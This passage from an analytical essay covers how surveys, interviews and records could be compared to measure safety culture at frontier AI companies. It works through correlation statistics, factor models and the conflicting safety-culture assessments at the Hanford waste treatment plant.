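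The same comparison is weaker for Anthropic, because Mills's article is the source for both the employees' fears and the pre-training delay. She spoke to different people about each, but her evidence for the delay is a company spokesperson's statement.

A researcher could compare what Meta and Google DeepMind promise whistleblowers with how they have treated particular critics. That would test whether the companies keep their promises, but not whether a survey or an interview would give the same answer. A researcher could also compare xAI's written protections with the five leaks that AIWI counted. One of them came from more than 30 current and former workers, but it was about xAI's chatbot, Grok, producing child sexual abuse material, so it didn't concern catastrophic risk.

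DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral provide almost no evidence to compare. The Future of Life Institute found no public whistleblowing policies at these companies and no reports of leaks or retaliation. Some of its experts thought there was too little to evaluate, while others counted the lack of reported retaliation in the companies' favor.

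## How much can be learned from a handful of companies?

Even a complete matrix for today's frontier developers would leave a lot of doubt, because there are so few such companies. Suppose a researcher filled every cell for seven companies and found that survey scores and records for one trait correlated at 0.60. That is well above the 0.2 to 0.4 typical of the American nuclear survey. But the 95 percent range, roughly the true correlations compatible with the data, runs from −0.28 to 0.93, so the two methods might agree almost perfectly or mildly contradict each other.

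To find this range, the researcher first converts the correlation, r, into a quantity whose chance errors are easier to describe:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

For a correlation of 0.60, z is 0.69. Its standard error, the typical size of a chance error, is 1 ÷ √(n − 3), where n is the number of companies. With seven companies that is 0.5. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives −0.29 and 1.67, which convert back to correlations of −0.28 and 0.93. The same calculation for other cases gives:

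| Compared | Correlation | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| 7 companies | 0.60 | −0.28 to 0.93 |
| 9 companies | 0.60 | −0.11 to 0.90 |
| 63 nuclear sites | 0.37 | 0.13 to 0.57 |

With seven companies, a correlation must reach about 0.75 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of that size would have about a one in ten chance of finding a significant result, and the correlation it reported would then be at least two and a half times the true one. A study would need about 85 companies to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3.

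Even if these seven companies make up the whole industry, and so aren't a sample, the correlation could be very different the next year. The 0.60 would describe those companies exactly for the year it was measured, but their scores would still depend partly on luck, such as who answered the survey and whether a difficult concern happened to arise.

A single company can also produce the entire correlation. If six companies show no relationship between survey and records, and the seventh is about three standard deviations below their average on both, the correlation across all seven is 0.60. The researcher would learn that one company looks bad by both methods, which may be important, but not whether the methods can rank the other six.

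### Employees, teams and companies

Surveying thousands of employees doesn't make up for having only a few companies. A researcher with 1,000 responses from each of seven companies might copy each company's record next to every response and treat the result as 7,000 cases. The confidence interval for a correlation of 0.60 would shrink to between 0.58 and 0.61. This precision would be false, because there are still only seven different company records.

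Correlations can also differ between levels of analysis, meaning that individuals, teams and companies can each show a different relationship between the same two measures. In this invented example, three employees at each company rate its safety culture, and the researcher counts the concerns that each has raised:

| Company | Employees' ratings | Concerns each raised | Average rating | Average concerns |
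|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2, 3, 4 | 4, 3, 2 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 3, 4, 5 | 5, 4, 3 | 4 | 4 |

Within each company, the correlation is −1, perhaps because the people who see the most problems give the worst ratings. Across the company averages, it is 1, perhaps because staff speak up more at companies that listen. If the researcher pools all nine employees and ignores where they work, it is 0. All three figures are correct, but only the correlation across averages compares companies.

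Real differences between individual-level and group-level correlations are usually smaller. Beus and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis in which safety climate correlated with past injuries at −0.16 for individuals and −0.29 for groups.

### When to average staff answers

The intraclass correlation, or ICC(1), helps show whether an average of staff answers describes a group. It is the share of the variation in individual answers that lies between groups rather than within them. A value of 0 means that knowing where people work would not help predict their answers, while 1 means that everyone in a group gives the same answer.

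A related figure, ICC(2), is the reliability of a group's average. With k respondents per group, it is:

ICC(2) = k × ICC(1) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ICC(1))

Beus and colleagues had 1,249 respondents in 186 workgroups, about 6.7 per group, and found an ICC(1) of 0.22. The formula gives a reliability of 0.65, as they report. In the American nuclear survey, willingness to raise concerns had a reliability of about 0.51. That implies an ICC(1) of only about 0.02, so nearly all the variation was between people at the same site.

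Surveying many people at each company can make up for a low ICC(1). If the ICC(1) is 0.05, a company's score has a reliability of 0.84 with 100 respondents and 0.98 with 1,000. The extra 900 respondents would make each company's score slightly more accurate, but the researcher would still have only seven scores to correlate.

High reliability isn't enough to justify averaging staff ratings. Suppose 100 safety researchers at a company rate its response to warnings at 2 out of 5, and 100 product staff rate it at 4. The average of 3 may be very stable from one survey to the next, yet it describes neither group. Before averaging, a researcher should check that the sample represents the staff and that colleagues broadly agree. If colleagues disagree, the researcher should report separate scores.

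Agreement among colleagues matters most for questions about the company. Beus and colleagues removed statements about the respondent, such as "I regularly contribute to our safety efforts", because they wanted to measure how people saw their group. The proposed matrix includes one statement about the respondent, on whether they were ready to raise a concern. Even if colleagues answer it differently, the average shows how ready the staff are overall.

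An anonymous survey can't show whether the people who say they would speak up actually do, because a researcher would need names or identifying codes to match each person's answers to the company's log of concerns. But if anonymous respondents state which team they are on, the researcher can compare each team's average answers with its record in the log.

Beus and colleagues compared 64 workgroups, with 504 employees in total, at a petrochemical company. Groups with a better safety climate had fewer recorded injuries over the next six months. The correlation was −0.25, with a 95 percent range of about −0.47 to almost 0. The study included any group with at least two usable responses. An AI company's staff would probably want a higher minimum, such as ten, which would protect respondents better but exclude small teams.

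Even if teams that felt safer raised more concerns, that still wouldn't show that the people who felt ready to speak up were the ones who did. One outspoken colleague might raise every concern in a team where everyone feels safe.

### Splitting scores into trait, method and error

With enough cases, researchers can use a factor model to estimate the trait, method and error parts of each score. A factor is an unobserved quantity, such as a company's true responsiveness to warnings, that researchers infer from how the scores correlate.

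The model closest to Campbell and Fiske's reasoning is the three-part one used earlier to show the effect of a shared method. It is called "correlated traits, correlated methods" because traits can correlate with other traits, and methods with other methods. Maul (2013) points out in *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement* that a method factor is an attribute of whoever is being measured. In a matrix of companies, the interview factor might be how guarded each company's staff are with interviewers.

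Three traits and three methods give nine measures. These have nine variances (how much each score varies) and 36 covariances (how much each pair varies together), for a total of 45 observed numbers. The model has 33 unknowns, or parameters:

| Parameters | Number |
|---|---|
| Trait loadings | 9 |
| Method loadings | 9 |
| Error variances | 9 |
| Correlations between traits | 3 |
| Correlations between methods | 3 |
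| **Total** | **33** |

Schmitt and Stults describe a fuller version in which every trait can also correlate with every method. That adds nine parameters, for a total of 42, and makes the model harder to estimate.

With only seven companies, the 45 observed numbers are not separate pieces of evidence, so they are not enough to estimate 33 parameters reliably. Any six of the nine measures will normally predict the other three perfectly, even if every score is random, because six predictors and a constant can fit any seven points. The usual test of the model's fit also can't be calculated. It uses the logarithm of the determinant, a number calculated from the whole table of variances and covariances. With seven companies the determinant is zero, so its logarithm is undefined.

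This model often fails even with much more data. Marsh and Bailey, in *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, tried it on 255 matrices built from a survey of American schoolboys and 180 from simulated data. It produced a proper solution, one without impossible results such as a negative variance, for only 24 percent of the real matrices and 22 percent of the simulated ones. For small matrices with small samples, it failed for all of the real matrices and 90 percent of the simulated ones. The smallest samples had 125 and 160 people.

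The "correlated uniquenesses" model is much easier to fit. It has no method factors, but scores from the same method can correlate in the parts that the traits don't explain, called uniquenesses. Marsh and Bailey got proper solutions with it for 99 percent of the real matrices and 96 percent of the simulated ones.

For safety culture, the drawback of the correlated uniquenesses model is that it treats different methods as unrelated. If fear affects both surveys and interviews, the model attributes the resulting agreement to the trait. If all three methods overlapped as much as the survey and interview did in the earlier invented example, the model would fit perfectly but overestimate both the trait's share of the variation (49 percent instead of 36) and the correlation between traits (0.48 instead of 0.30). Marsh and Bailey found much smaller errors, with trait loadings about 0.02 too high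 on average, but their simulated methods mostly overlapped less or not at all.

A third model has one fewer method factor than methods. In *A Multitrait-Multimethod Model with Minimal Assumptions*, Eid proposed choosing a reference method and defining each trait as what that method measures. The method factors then show how the other methods differ from the reference method. With three traits, three methods and one score for each trait-method pair, the model has 28 parameters.

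*Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models* (Geiser, Bishop and Lockhart, 2015) recommends this approach for "structurally different" methods. Unlike two randomly chosen employees rating the same team, a survey and a log of concerns are not interchangeable. In the paper's simulations, giving every such method its own factor more often made one of the factors unstable, and the usual measures of fit frequently failed to show that the model was wrong.

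*What Do Teachers Think About Their Students' Inclusion* applied the model to 329 students, with their self-reports as the reference. Teachers' ratings had loadings of 0.58 to 0.63 on students' views of their own academic ability, but only 0.14 to 0.32 on how socially included students felt. If company records were the reference for safety culture, a similar analysis could show which traits staff surveys capture best. But if staff knew about ignored warnings that were missing from the records, their accurate answers would appear as a method effect, because the records are the reference.

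### The extended Campbell-Fiske framework

Marsh, first author on the study of schoolboys, has since argued for keeping Campbell and Fiske's table and improving the statistics behind it. Marsh and colleagues measure each combination of trait and method with several questions, then use a factor model to estimate how the combinations would correlate without random error. These estimates are known as latent correlations. Because the model doesn't try to separate traits from methods, it rarely has the convergence problems that affect models that do.

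Marsh and colleagues then turn the original criteria into formal tests. A researcher estimates the difference between a validity and its baseline, along with the standard error, instead of just noting that the validity is higher. Marsh and colleagues also treat traits and methods equally. For example, a gap between managers' and engineers' answers might be a method effect or the most important finding about a company.

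Their illustration used 18,047 eighth-grade students and measured five traits in each of five school subjects, with the subjects in the place of methods. These are three of the 300 latent correlations:

| Compared with confidence in math | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Confidence in physics | 0.51 |
| Extrinsic motivation in math | 0.35 |
| Extrinsic motivation in physics | 0.20 |

If confidence is treated as the trait, the validity is 0.51. That is 0.31 above the baseline of 0.20 and 0.16 above the correlation within math, which is 0.35, so confidence passes both tests. If math is treated as the trait, the validity is 0.35. That is 0.15 above the baseline but 0.16 below 0.51, so math fails the stricter test. Whenever one passes the stricter test, the other always fails it by the same margin. Across all traits and subjects, validities averaged 0.43 and baselines 0.15, but the margin on the stricter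 test was only 0.04.

The framework can't make up for having too few companies. The standard error of the 0.51 was 0.011, but with seven companies it would be about 0.3. Marsh and colleagues recommend more than 200 cases and at least three questions or other indicators for each factor. Company records would often supply only one number per cell. A researcher could get two by randomly dividing the logged concerns into halves, and two are sometimes enough to fit the model.

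Like Spearman's correction, latent correlations remove only random error, so they would still include the effects of fear.

### Designs that could work

Comparing teams within companies would provide many more cases. With 15 teams at each of seven companies, a researcher could test whether teams that score above their company's average in the survey also have better records than its average. A correlation of 0.37 would have a range of about 0.19 to 0.53. Thirty teams per company would provide 210 cases, just above Marsh and colleagues' minimum.

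This design could show that the methods agree about teams. Subtracting the company averages removes any bias that affects everyone at a company equally, such as a general reluctance to criticize it. But it also removes real differences between companies, so the result wouldn't show that the methods can rank companies. The design would work poorly for studying the priority of safety over release speed if senior executives set that priority for the whole company. Differences in the teams' work are another confounder, as they were at the packaging factory, so the researcher should compare teams that do similar work. The companies would also have to agree to take part, and those that did might be unusually open.

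Repeating the surveys, interviews and observations could show whether they pick up the same changes. If a company starts to answer concerns more slowly, for example, its survey scores should fall. Comparing each company with its own past removes the effects of stable differences such as size or business model, but not of events that change both measures, such as a new law, a scandal or the departure of the most critical staff.

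Measuring seven companies every quarter for two years would provide 56 sets of scores, but they would not be independent. If each method's scores correlate at 0.7 from one quarter to the next, the 56 sets provide less information than 20 independent sets would. Marsh and Bailey used four waves of the schoolboy survey as if they were four methods, and Marsh and colleagues endorse this use of waves. For safety culture, agreement between repeated surveys would mainly be evidence that the survey is reliable, so the researcher would still need interviews or records in each wave.

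A descriptive case comparison is the most practical design for a few companies. Instead of calculating a correlation, the researcher sets out the survey, interview and record scores for each trait side by side, with the uncertainty in each. This can reveal gaps that a correlation would miss. For example, 85 percent of staff might say their company deals with concerns promptly, when the company decided only 20 percent of logged cases within 30 days. One company is enough to discover such a gap, or to disprove a claim that the company always decides within 30 days.

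Even if surveys generally track conduct, a few cases can't separate the effects of safety culture from those of differences in company size, products, staff and record-keeping. Two methods can also agree by chance. If they ranked seven companies at random, they would put the same company last one time in seven. Researchers should therefore decide in advance what would count as agreement, and include every company with adequate data instead of choosing the most striking cases.

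## What should be concluded when the methods disagree?

When staff say their company deals with concerns promptly but its log shows long delays, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is right. Staff may be afraid to say otherwise, they may not know what is in the log, or the log may be a poor measure. Choosing between these explanations takes further evidence and can be hard. For example, several teams assessed the safety culture of a nuclear construction project in Washington State within a few years and reached different conclusions.

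### Five assessments of one plant

In 2010, Bechtel National was building a plant at the Hanford Site to turn as much as 56 million gallons of radioactive waste into glass. Its customer, the US Department of Energy, supervised the work through a local office. On July 1, an engineering manager named Walter Tamosaitis raised safety concerns at a project meeting. Managers removed him from the project the next day, and he wrote to an independent federal safety board.

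The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Safety Culture at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* (2011) reported the results of the investigation that followed. In response to a directive from the Secretary of Energy, Bechtel then engaged six nuclear industry veterans, Reyes, Diaz and colleagues, who wrote *Assessment and Recommendations for Improving the Safety and Quality Culture* (2011). The department also sent its own Office of Enforcement and Oversight, which published its first results in *Assessment of the Nuclear Safety Culture and Management of Nuclear Safety Concerns* (2012). The office repeated the assessment in 2014 and again for the Department of Energy's *Follow-up Assessment of Safety Culture at the Hanford Site* (2015).

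| Assessment | Sponsor | Evidence | Finding about raising concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety board, June 2011 | Independent federal agency | 45 witnesses and more than 30,000 pages of documents | A "chilled atmosphere"; managers suppressed technical dissent |
| Reyes and colleagues, November 2011 | Bechtel | About 90 interviews, a survey of more than 2,750 employees, documents, observation | "No widespread evidence" of either |
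| Department, January 2012 | Its own oversight office | Interviews, focus groups, rating scales, observation, surveys, documents | Reluctance in many groups at Bechtel and fear of retaliation in some; federal staff reluctant but not afraid |
| Department, 2014 | Same | Same methods | Federal staff still unsure they could challenge managers; little change in much of Bechtel |
| Department, 2015 | Same | Same methods, with 349 people interviewed and 678 survey replies | Improvement at both, but some construction workers still feared consequences |

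The Board and the contractor's team both found that tension was unusually high between the people responsible for safety analysis and those responsible for design and construction, that technical issues went unresolved for too long, and that the removal of Tamosaitis had done damage. The Hanford Advisory Board's *Waste Treatment Plant (WTP) Safety Culture* (2012), draft advice from a public advisory panel, noted that the two had many similar findings but reached considerably different conclusions.

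The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board had dated documents but no survey. In July 2009, a Bechtel study found that radioactive particles at Hanford would settle at 0.1 to 0.3 centimeters per second, while the project's safety calculations assumed 1.0. The department's chief of nuclear safety testified that nobody had shared the study, and in late 2010 a consultant had to work out the same range again. In August 2010, the project received another report, which cast doubt on the plant's protection against an accidental nuclear chain reaction, but nobody acted on it until February 2011.

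Reyes and colleagues set out to test the Board's two findings. In their survey, the statement "We have a strong nuclear safety culture at WTP" scored 4.29 out of 5. "Management suppresses technical dissent" scored 3.61 after reversal, so that a high score was good, and "Issues take too long to get resolved" scored 2.39, the lowest of all. The average was 4.04. Interviewees were more divided. Some said there was no chilled atmosphere, some said there was, and some said the Board's own hearing had chilled them. Reyes and colleagues deliberately limited how many comments they printed on each theme, so readers can't tell how many interviewees held each view, or how many would have counted as "widespread".

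Bechtel paid for the team, and two of the team's members had already served on panels that reviewed technical disputes at the project. But the Board wasn't neutral either, since it was in open conflict with the department by then. The Board's main examples were also older, from 2009 and 2010, while Reyes and colleagues gave heavy weight to conditions in late 2011.

The department's first assessment is a better comparison for the contractor's because both took place in the same months and combined interviews with surveys. It still found reluctance to raise concerns in many groups at Bechtel, so neither timing nor methods easily explain why their findings differ. The Department of Energy (2012) accepted its oversight office's findings.

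### One team and five methods

The Department of Energy's assessors wanted their methods to agree. They mapped the organization, held interviews and focus groups, used behaviorally anchored rating scales, observed meetings and work, and ran a survey through an outside company. Nine of the ten people on the 2015 team had taken part in the earlier rounds, which the department presented as a way to keep the assessments consistent.

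It also meant that the same people collected most of the evidence, interpreted it and decided whether it agreed. An assessor who has spent two weeks hearing that things are getting better may give more weight to survey results that fit. The 2015 results for the federal office gave the team plenty to choose from. The survey covered 12 norms, meaning kinds of behavior that staff thought their workplace expected, and the rating scales covered ten aspects of how the office worked:

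| Measure at the federal office | Better in 2015 than in 2014 | Better in 2015 than in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 survey norms | 12 | 8 |
| 10 rating scales | 4 | 1 |

The department concluded that its quantitative and qualitative results both showed improvement. It printed all ten rating scales in an appendix, but its conclusions about the federal office cite only the one on identifying and resolving problems, because staff had rated it second highest. The score on that scale was 3.28, slightly higher than in 2014 but far below the 2011 score of 4.12.

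The conclusion may still be right. None of the changes in the 12 norms was statistically significant, and only two of the changes in the rating scales were, one an increase and the other a decrease. The norms and the scales also measured different things, so they didn't have to change in the same direction. But these results are better described as mixed than as convergent.

A team that can choose its comparisons after seeing the data will nearly always find some agreement. If ten scales are each as likely to rise as to fall, and move independently, the chance that at least one rises is 99.9 percent. Assessors can reduce the risk of mistaking chance for agreement by deciding in advance which scale to compare with which survey question. Besides the blinding described earlier, they can also have a different analyst write up each method's results before seeing the others. One experienced team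 may be good enough for a manager who only wants to know where to look for problems, but its findings are weaker support for a claim that five methods independently confirmed a result.

### How managers read the later surveys

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Effectiveness of Actions to Improve WTP Safety Culture* (2019) reports that positive answers to safety culture questions at the federal office rose by 22.4 percentage points between 2013 and 2017. The office's managers took this as proof that their corrective actions had worked, particularly the creation of two groups to monitor the culture, and the Board's staff agreed. By 2019, the Board was satisfied and had closed its recommendation.

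The survey is good evidence that answers improved but weaker evidence of why, because the office had also hired more people, moved its staff into one building and started new management training. Without a similar office to compare it with that had made only some of these changes, nobody can tell what the two groups contributed.

The Department of Energy's *Independent Assessment of Safety Culture Survey Methods and Interpretation* (2023) examined how Bechtel and its partner company ran their own surveys. The companies had significantly reworded several validated questions without checking whether the new versions still measured the same things. In 2021, 58 percent of staff replied. If, hypothetically, 80 percent of those had answered positively, the true share among all staff could have been anywhere from 46 to 88 percent, depending on how the rest would have answered.

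Small changes in wording can greatly affect survey results. The department's survey asked federal staff in 2014 how far management tolerated retaliation, but in 2015 it asked how far management did *not* tolerate it. The score, adjusted for the reversal, fell from 4.27 to 3.63, and the department warned that staff might simply have understood the new question differently.

The contractor also arranged outside assessments based on interviews and observation. These weren't fully independent of the surveys, because the assessors reviewed the survey results and then judged whether their own findings agreed with them. Half of the assessors came from other Hanford or department organizations and worked in pairs with the contractor's representatives. One interview question asked whether leaders were often seen observing, coaching, reinforcing standards and promptly correcting deviations, so an employee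 whose manager did only some of these had no clear way to answer.

The Department of Energy praised senior managers for using the results in their decisions and sharing them with staff. But the survey reports consisted mostly of charts and tables, and didn't explain which findings mattered most. They didn't give response rates for individual groups, or show whether the differences between groups were larger than chance would produce. They also didn't describe how anyone had combined the scores with other evidence, such as the 226 written comments from 2021. The people who ran the survey had no specific training in survey methods, and the department warned that important concerns could be missed as a result.

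### Good survey scores beside poor conduct

There are at least five ways to explain a good survey score at an organization with a poor record, and each calls for different evidence:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Staff are afraid to answer frankly | Scores fall when staff trust that they are anonymous; former staff describe the same events more critically |
| Staff are sincere but mistaken | Few can say how recent cases ended, and their answers change when they see the record |
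| The average hides a subculture | The group closest to the hazard gives much lower scores than everyone else |
| One measure lags behind the other | The gap closes when researchers repeat both measures |
| The indicator is bad | An audit shows that the record counts the wrong events |

Fear may have affected what staff told interviewers at Hanford. The Department of Energy's *Independent Oversight Review, Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant Project* (2010) reported that most staff did not share some colleagues' concerns about retaliation, but the Board pointed out that managers had escorted staff to those interviews. Fear can also make the injury record look better than it is. In 2015, some construction workers said they hesitated to report minor injuries because they expected blame, a drug test or a greater risk of layoff. A low injury count and a good survey score could then agree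 because people were afraid both to report injuries and to answer the survey candidly.

Staff can also answer honestly but be mistaken. Few of the people who answered the 2011 survey would have known about the study of settling particles, so most could not have considered it when judging whether managers suppressed dissent. To test this explanation, a researcher could ask respondents what happened to a few specific concerns before asking how well management handles concerns in general.

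An average can hide a subculture even if everyone is frank and well informed. In an invented example, 900 employees rate the culture at 4.3 and the 100 who analyze nuclear hazards rate it at 2.0, but the overall score is still 4.07. In the department's 2015 assessment, construction workers rated communication between departments at 2.1, while other staff rated it at 3.5. The 2023 review mentions cases elsewhere in the department where a satisfied majority had hidden a serious problem in one group.

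The methods can disagree because they reflect different periods. Federal staff in 2015 were hopeful about a strategic plan that their managers hadn't finished, so their answers may partly have reflected what they expected. A record that covers several years may include the conduct of managers who have since left. Dated records and repeated surveys can show which measure changed first.

Of the five explanations, a hidden subculture seems to fit the 2011 evidence best. The survey's average score was high, but the analysts flagged suppression of dissent as a possible area for improvement in three departments, including the one that covered nuclear safety. The Energy Department found fear in some groups and large cultural differences between them. The Board's witnesses included safety specialists who described pressure from managers. Reyes and colleagues could therefore have been right that most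 of the workforce felt free to speak, and the Board could have been right that the people responsible for raising nuclear safety issues did not. The Board's investigative record isn't public, so outsiders can't check how many of its witnesses came from those groups.

### Why some counts have no fixed direction

The number of concerns staff report depends on how many problems they notice and what share of those they report. If staff notice 100 problems and report 30 percent of them, there will be 30 reports. The count will double to 60 if they come to trust the system and report 60 percent, which would be good news, but also if the number of problems doubles, which would be bad.

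Bechtel's corrective action system shows how hard such counts are to interpret. The number of reports fell every year after 2015, with no matching fall in activity, while the surveys were more favorable than in 2011. Staff also filed seven anonymous reports in the latest year, up from four in the previous two years combined. The Board's staff thought a high number of reports generally shows willingness to speak up, so they treated the decline as a possible weakness and suggested that Bechtel find the cause.

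The cause of the decline was unclear. The Board's staff also noticed that the reports seldom covered problems found in the field. Bechtel replied that workers could report those problems through other processes, and that a single report should cover a pattern of similar incidents. The count therefore depends partly on which problems staff are expected to report in this system, as well as on their willingness to report them. The rise in anonymous reports is too small to be strong evidence either way.

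The project also had an employee concerns program, which covered issues including safety, fraud and harassment. From January 2012 to June 2018, Bechtel recorded 414 cases, and only one was about nuclear safety. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board treated use of such programs, without a significant decline, as evidence that they were healthy. The 414 cases show that employees were willing to use this one for some concerns. The single nuclear safety case could mean that engineers preferred other channels, had few concerns, or didn't trust the program with serious ones.

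A complaint to a regulator is different from a report inside the organization. Someone who goes outside has usually either tried the internal route or expects it to fail, as Tamosaitis did when he wrote to the Board after losing his position. A rise in outside complaints is therefore a worse sign than a rise in internal reports, which fits the finding that American nuclear sites with better survey scores tended to have fewer allegations. Looking at both counts together is more informative than looking at either alone:

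| | Complaints to the regulator fall | Complaints to the regulator rise |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal reports rise** | Probably more trust in internal channels | More problems, or more awareness of how to complain |
| **Internal reports fall** | Fewer problems, or general silence | Probably less trust in internal channels |

Publicity can inflate outside complaints too. After the Board published its findings in 2011, it received 31 communications from 23 individuals and two organizations. According to Reyes and colleagues, only six of the individuals had worked on the project, and ten claimed no connection with the site. The raw count would therefore have been a very poor measure of staff distrust.

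The best way to interpret an internal count of reported problems is to find out how many problems existed. Independent inspectors can look for problems themselves and check what share of them staff had already logged. In 2014, outside experts identified 519 design vulnerabilities in one of the Hanford plant's facilities, and Bechtel objected that the experts had not properly considered work already under way. Comparing the experts' list with Bechtel's earlier records would have tested that objection and given an estimate of what share of problems staff were reporting.

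### Is disagreement informative, or is the concept too vague?

The organizational psychologist Edgar Schein divided culture into three layers, which gives a reason to expect methods to disagree. Artifacts are what an observer can see, such as procedures, meetings and behavior. Espoused values are what people say they believe in. Basic assumptions lie underneath, so taken for granted that people rarely put them into words. Records and observation mostly capture artifacts, while surveys mostly capture espoused values, so a gap between what the two kinds of method find may reveal an assumption. At Hanford, managers stated that nobody would suffer for raising concerns, but many staff apparently assumed that anyone who threatened the schedule was not a team player.

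*Digging Deeper!* (Schöbel, Klostermann and colleagues, 2017) assessed two German nuclear plants using Schein's model, with several methods to reach its different layers. This makes differences between the methods easier to interpret. But if a survey measures values and observation measures artifacts, they don't measure the same trait, so their correlation doesn't belong on Campbell and Fiske's validity diagonal. Two plants are also too few to show whether gaps between layers predict anything about safety.

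In *Safety Culture as an Ongoing Process* (1998), John Carroll drew on work at a nuclear plant to argue that a culture survey is most useful as the start of an inquiry that involves the staff. At the federal office, staff became more confident between 2014 and 2015 that they could openly challenge management decisions (from 2.81 to 3.23) but slightly less confident that anyone addressed the concerns they raised (from 3.45 to 3.22). Managers could have started such an inquiry by asking staff why. However, staff who were afraid to answer the survey frankly may be just as guarded in the discussion that follows.

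Critics can object that safety culture is too poorly defined for any of this to work. The Hanford Advisory Board observed that people at the site used the term for four different things: workers' safety, the safe operation of the plant, whether the plant would work as designed, and whether staff could dissent without reprisal. If two assessors mean different things by it, their disagreement is not evidence about the organization. Schein's layers could make the problem worse, because an assessor can attribute any awkward result to a hidden assumption.

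The Hanford assessments support part of this objection. "Chilled atmosphere" had no agreed threshold, and the assessors never settled whether the plant had one. But vague definitions can't explain the whole dispute, since Reyes and colleagues were answering the same two questions as the Board. The assessors agreed much more closely that the project took too long to resolve safety issues, which is a narrower finding. The Board had documents that had waited for months, timely resolution got the lowest score in the 2011 survey, and interviewees repeatedly complained about delays. In 2017, Bechtel's own records showed it missing its targets for timely resolution. These sources weren't fully independent, because later assessors had read the earlier reports, but the dated records didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the culture. The objection is therefore strong against a single verdict on "the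 culture" but much weaker against a finding about a specific, clearly defined trait.

An assessor should also test Schein's account. If staff at a plant assume that it's dangerous to threaten the schedule, they should be slower to raise concerns that would cause delay than equally serious ones that wouldn't, and managers who share the assumption should be slower to act on them. The assessor can write down these predictions before checking them against a dated log. If the two kinds of concern get the same treatment, the assessor should drop the explanation and look again for errors in the survey or the record.

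Until the disagreement is explained, an assessor should report the conflicting results for each trait separately, because averaging a good survey score with a poor record would hide the problem. Managers don't need to wait for that explanation before they act. The report that sat unread at Hanford for six months needed attention whatever the staff thought of the safety culture.
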